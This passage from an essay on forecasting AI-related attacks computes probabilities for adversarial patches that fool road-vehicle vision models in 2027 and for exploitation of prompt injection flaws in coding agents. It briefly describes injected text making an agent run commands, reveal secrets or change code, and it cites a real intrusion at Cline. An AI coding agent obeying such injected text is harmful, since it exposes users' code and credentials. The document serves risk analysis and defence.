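| 50% | 74.9 | 38.4 | 19% |
| 100% | 511 | 512 | 29% |

The prior also has a large influence when there are no events to learn from. A prior that gives every rate equal weight yields 1 − E/(E + e), which raises the 5% to 10% and the 29% to 50%. Quoting any of these figures to a decimal place would therefore be misleading.

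If monitors detect 20% of events, nine years with no detected events are equivalent to only 1.8 years of complete observation. The chance that an event happens next year rises to 1 − √(1.8/2.8), or about 20%. But the chance that somebody observes one remains 5%, because detection will be just as poor next year.

### A harmful patch on a road vehicle in 2027

Forecasters need to set resolution criteria, the rules for deciding what happened, before anyone knows the outcome. In August 2025, ESET announced PromptLock as the first AI-powered ransomware, but it turned out to be a university prototype, according to SiliconANGLE. Anyone who had resolved a forecast on the day of the announcement would have got the outcome wrong.

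The first worked forecast is that somebody will harm the users of a road vehicle with an adversarial patch by the end of 2027. It comes true only if an event meets all of these conditions:

- Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, a car, lorry or bus on a public road misreads a printed, painted or projected pattern.
- Somebody used a computer to optimise the pattern against a vision model. Graffiti, tape and ordinary fake signs don't count.
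- The vehicle's owner had not agreed to a test.
- The misreading contributes to an injury or at least $10,000 of damage.
- The police, a court, a safety regulator or the manufacturer confirms the cause publicly by 31 March 2028.

The starting rate comes from the event-free formula. Researchers demonstrated stickers on road signs in 2017, which leaves nine years from 2018 to 2026. The calculation assumes that no case in those years met the criteria, although a small local case would be easy to overlook. It also assumes that the number of vehicles that read signs grew by 20% a year. The result is a 10% chance, or a total hazard of 0.111.

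| Step | Factor | Total hazard | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine event-free years, 20% growth | None | 0.111 | Assumed record and growth |
| Weak motives, easier alternatives and poor transfer | × 0.25 | 0.028 | Assumed |
| AI tools make patches easier to design | × 1.3 | 0.036 | Assumed |
| Confirmation must arrive within three months | × 0.8 | 0.029 | Assumed |

The final hazard gives a probability of about 3%. The factor of 0.25 is defensible because the Jeffreys prior represents a forecaster who knows nothing about why an attacker would want to do this. A forecaster who knows that a vandal can simply steal the sign should give high rates less weight than the prior does. The factor could still count the obstacles twice, since they also helped to produce the nine quiet years. Poor transfer doesn't get a separate factor because it overlaps with the other obstacles.

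A second estimate can start from the attackers. Assume that five people worldwide make a serious attempt in 2027. A patch on a public sign will meet many models of car, so it only has to fool one of them. Two of the six stop-sign patches that Wang and colleagues tested did so, which suggests a chance of about a third. Assume also that 5% of successful patches lead to enough harm, since drivers can still see the sign, and that 20% of those cases are confirmed in time:

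5 × 1/3 × 0.05 × 0.2 ≈ 0.017

This gives a probability of 1.7%. A reasonable forecast between the two estimates is 2%, with a range of 0.5% to 6%. The range is wide because changing the factor for motives and other obstacles to 0.05 gives 0.6%, and changing it to 0.5 gives 5.6%.

A forecaster should account for new evidence by multiplying the odds of the event (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the event is going to happen, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event isn't. For example, suppose that the police would find a harmless patch on a public sign in 25% of cases that later led to harm and in 5% of cases that didn't. The likelihood ratio is 5, so finding such a patch would raise the odds from 0.0204 to 0.102, and the probability from 2% to about 9%.

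| Observation | Odds multiplied by | New forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Police find an optimised patch on a public sign, with no harm done | 5 | 9% |
| A seller advertises patches for a named model of car | 3 | 6% |
| Tests show that optimised fake signs make several commercial cars brake | 2 | 4% |
| Most manufacturers start checking signs against a map | 0.5 | 1% |

All these ratios are assumptions. The forecast should also fall as time passes, to about 1% if nothing has happened by the end of June 2027, when half the period will be left.

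### A new prompt injection flaw in a coding agent

The second forecast concerns the next prompt injection flaw that somebody discloses in a widely used coding agent, and whether anyone exploits it within 30 days. The criteria are:

- The agent has at least a million users or installs.
- A public report in 2027 describes how text from a stranger makes the agent run a command, reveal a secret or change code. The clock starts on the day of the first such report.
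- By day 30, somebody attempts the attack on a system whose owner had not agreed to a test. Failed attempts and attacks on decoys count, but scanning doesn't.
- The attacker's motive doesn't matter.
- The vendor, CISA, VulnCheck or a security company with logs of the attack publishes the evidence within six months.

The phrase "by day 30" includes attacks before disclosure. The intruder at Cline planted the injection 13 days before Khan published the flaw, so counting only later attempts would have excluded it. The rule on motive avoids an argument over whether that intruder was a bug hunter.

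The forecast starts from the rate for all new software flaws, about 0.6% of which have evidence of exploitation within 31 days. In the 2019 data behind EPSS, attackers exploited 16.5% of flaws with proof-of-concept code within a year, compared with 3.7% of all flaws. This suggests multiplying the starting rate by a factor of about 4.5 for a flaw with a public demonstration. The other factors in the table are assumptions.

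| Step | Low | Central | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting rate | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| A working demonstration is public | × 4.5 | × 4.5 | × 4.5 |
| Many people use the product | × 1 | × 2 | × 3 |
| The agent can run commands and reach passwords | × 1 | × 1.5 | × 2 |
| The vendor can update most copies quickly | × 0.6 | × 0.7 | × 0.9 |
| Attacks by prompt injection leave fewer records | × 0.4 | × 0.5 | × 0.8 |
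| Result | 0.6% | 2.8% | 12% |

The forecast has no factor for AI tools that write exploits, because a prompt injection needs hardly any code. Researchers prefer to attack popular products, so the factors for a public demonstration and a popular product overlap, which may make the central figure too high.

Past disclosures of similar flaws provide a rough check. When a record contains k exploited flaws out of n, the Jeffreys estimate for the next one is (k + 0.5)/(n + 1). Take the 15 reports by Rehberger that Willison listed, add Cline, and assume that nobody exploited any of the 15 within 30 days:

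(1 + 0.5)/(16 + 1) ≈ 9%

This estimate is probably too high, since Cline is in the sample only because somebody attacked it. If there were 100 comparable flaws and one attack, the estimate would be 1.5%. A forecast of 4% is between these two estimates and slightly above the table's result. The range is 1% to 12%. If the criteria required a victim, and one in three attempts produced a victim, the forecast would fall to just over 1%.

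| Observation | Odds multiplied by | New forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logs show strangers searching for vulnerable copies | 4 | 14% |
| Somebody releases a ready-made tool for the attack | 3 | 11% |
| The agent reads strangers' text automatically and can reach release credentials | 3 | 11% |
| The vendor switches off the affected feature before disclosure | 0.2 | 0.8% |

The factor of three for a ready-made tool comes from the same 2019 data, in which attackers exploited 37.1% of flaws with such a tool. The other factors are assumptions. A forecaster should be careful about multiplying several factors together because they can be related. For example, releasing a tool also leads to more searching.

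If there is no early sign of an attack, this forecast should fall faster than the one for patches. Among the flaws that Garrity recorded as exploited within 31 days in early 2026, attackers had exploited about 61% by the day of publication. If that pattern holds for coding agents and there is no sign of an attack by that day, the forecast falls from 4% to about 1.6%. In practice it should stay somewhat higher, because evidence of an early attack may take weeks to emerge.

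If researchers disclose 30 qualifying flaws in 2027, a number assumed here, and each has an independent 4% chance, the chance that attackers exploit at least one is

1 − 0.96³⁰ ≈ 71%

This calculation ignores uncertainty about the 4%. Suppose there is a 73% chance that the true rate is 1% for every flaw, and a 27% chance that it is 12%. The average is still 4%, but the chance of at least one exploited flaw falls to about 46%. The lower figure is the better forecast, because a mistake in the estimate for one flaw would probably apply to all 30.

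### Scoring the results

The Brier score for a single forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. If the forecast for patches stays at 2% and nothing happens, it scores 0.02², or 0.0004. If the event happens, it scores 0.98², or about 0.96. Neither score shows whether 2% was a good forecast, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen.

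The score becomes useful over many forecasts. Suppose three people each forecast the exploitation of 25 flaws, and attackers exploit one.

| Forecast for every flaw | Calculation | Average Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | (24 × 0.04² + 0.96²) ÷ 25 | 0.0384 |
| 0% | (24 × 0² + 1²) ÷ 25 | 0.0400 |
| 30% | (24 × 0.3² + 0.7²) ÷ 25 | 0.1060 |

The forecast of 4% scores best, and the alarmist forecast of 30% scores far worse. But because attacks are rare here, the forecast of 0% scores almost as well as the forecast of 4%. The logarithmic score is stricter. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a forecast of 0% for something that happens receives an infinitely bad score.

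Honesty pays under both rules. If the true chance is 4% and somebody forecasts q, the expected Brier score is

(q − 0.04)² + 0.0384

This is lowest when q is exactly 0.04, so an exaggerated warning makes the expected score worse, and so does false reassurance.

Vague criteria can affect a score more than poor judgement. If the NCSC meant a 30% chance when it called fully automated attacks "unlikely", its forecast scores 0.09 if JadePuffer doesn't count as one and 0.49 if it does. Two careful people could score the same forecast correctly and get results that differ by a factor of five.

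Forecasters can also test a forecast by counting outcomes. If 30 independent flaws each have a 4% chance of being exploited, about 1.2 should be exploited on average. If none are, the forecast may still be right, because that would happen 29% of the time. If five or more are, the forecaster should raise the estimate substantially, because a correct forecast would produce that result less than 1% of the time.

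### Do past rates mislead when attackers adapt?

Attack rates shift as attackers change their methods in response to better defences or new products. A forecast can also change the outcome. If a vendor reads a forecast of 11% and switches off the vulnerable feature, the attack may never happen, and the forecast will look too high. Forecasters should therefore record what defenders did before the deadline.

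The objection is strongest for new products. Leverett and colleagues could predict the total number of CVEs a year ahead to within 3% on average, but they say new products and sudden changes in publishing practice are difficult cases. Coding agents are a new product, so a forecast about them should have a wider range than one about web servers.

Still, many attackers avoid the effort of adapting. In Symantec's records, mass attackers used the same exploits for about two years. Constantin reports that the latest NCSC review found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. According to Martin, Horne warned that AI lets attackers exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a larger scale, not that it has created new ways to attack. If that is right, the old categories remain useful even if the rates within them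 rise.

A forecaster who expects quick adaptation can also build it into the calculation by giving old evidence less weight. Suppose each quiet year counts half as much as the one after it. Nine quiet years at constant exposure are then worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/256, or about two years, and the chance of a first event next year becomes

1 − √(2/3) ≈ 18%

That compares with 5% when every year counts equally. Forecasters who disagree about adaptation can now debate how quickly old evidence loses value, and can use later outcomes to check whose estimate was closer.

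The objection also leaves open whether a forecast is too high or too low, because defenders adapt too, as the companies behind Cline, Bankr and Meta's assistant did after the attacks. Someone who rejects past rates altogether still needs another way to get a number, and the alternatives tried so far have mostly been warnings that nobody can score. Past rates are a better place to start, provided the forecaster abandons them when the scores get worse. For the forecast about coding agents, a few exploited flaws in the first months of 2027 would be enough reason to abandon them.
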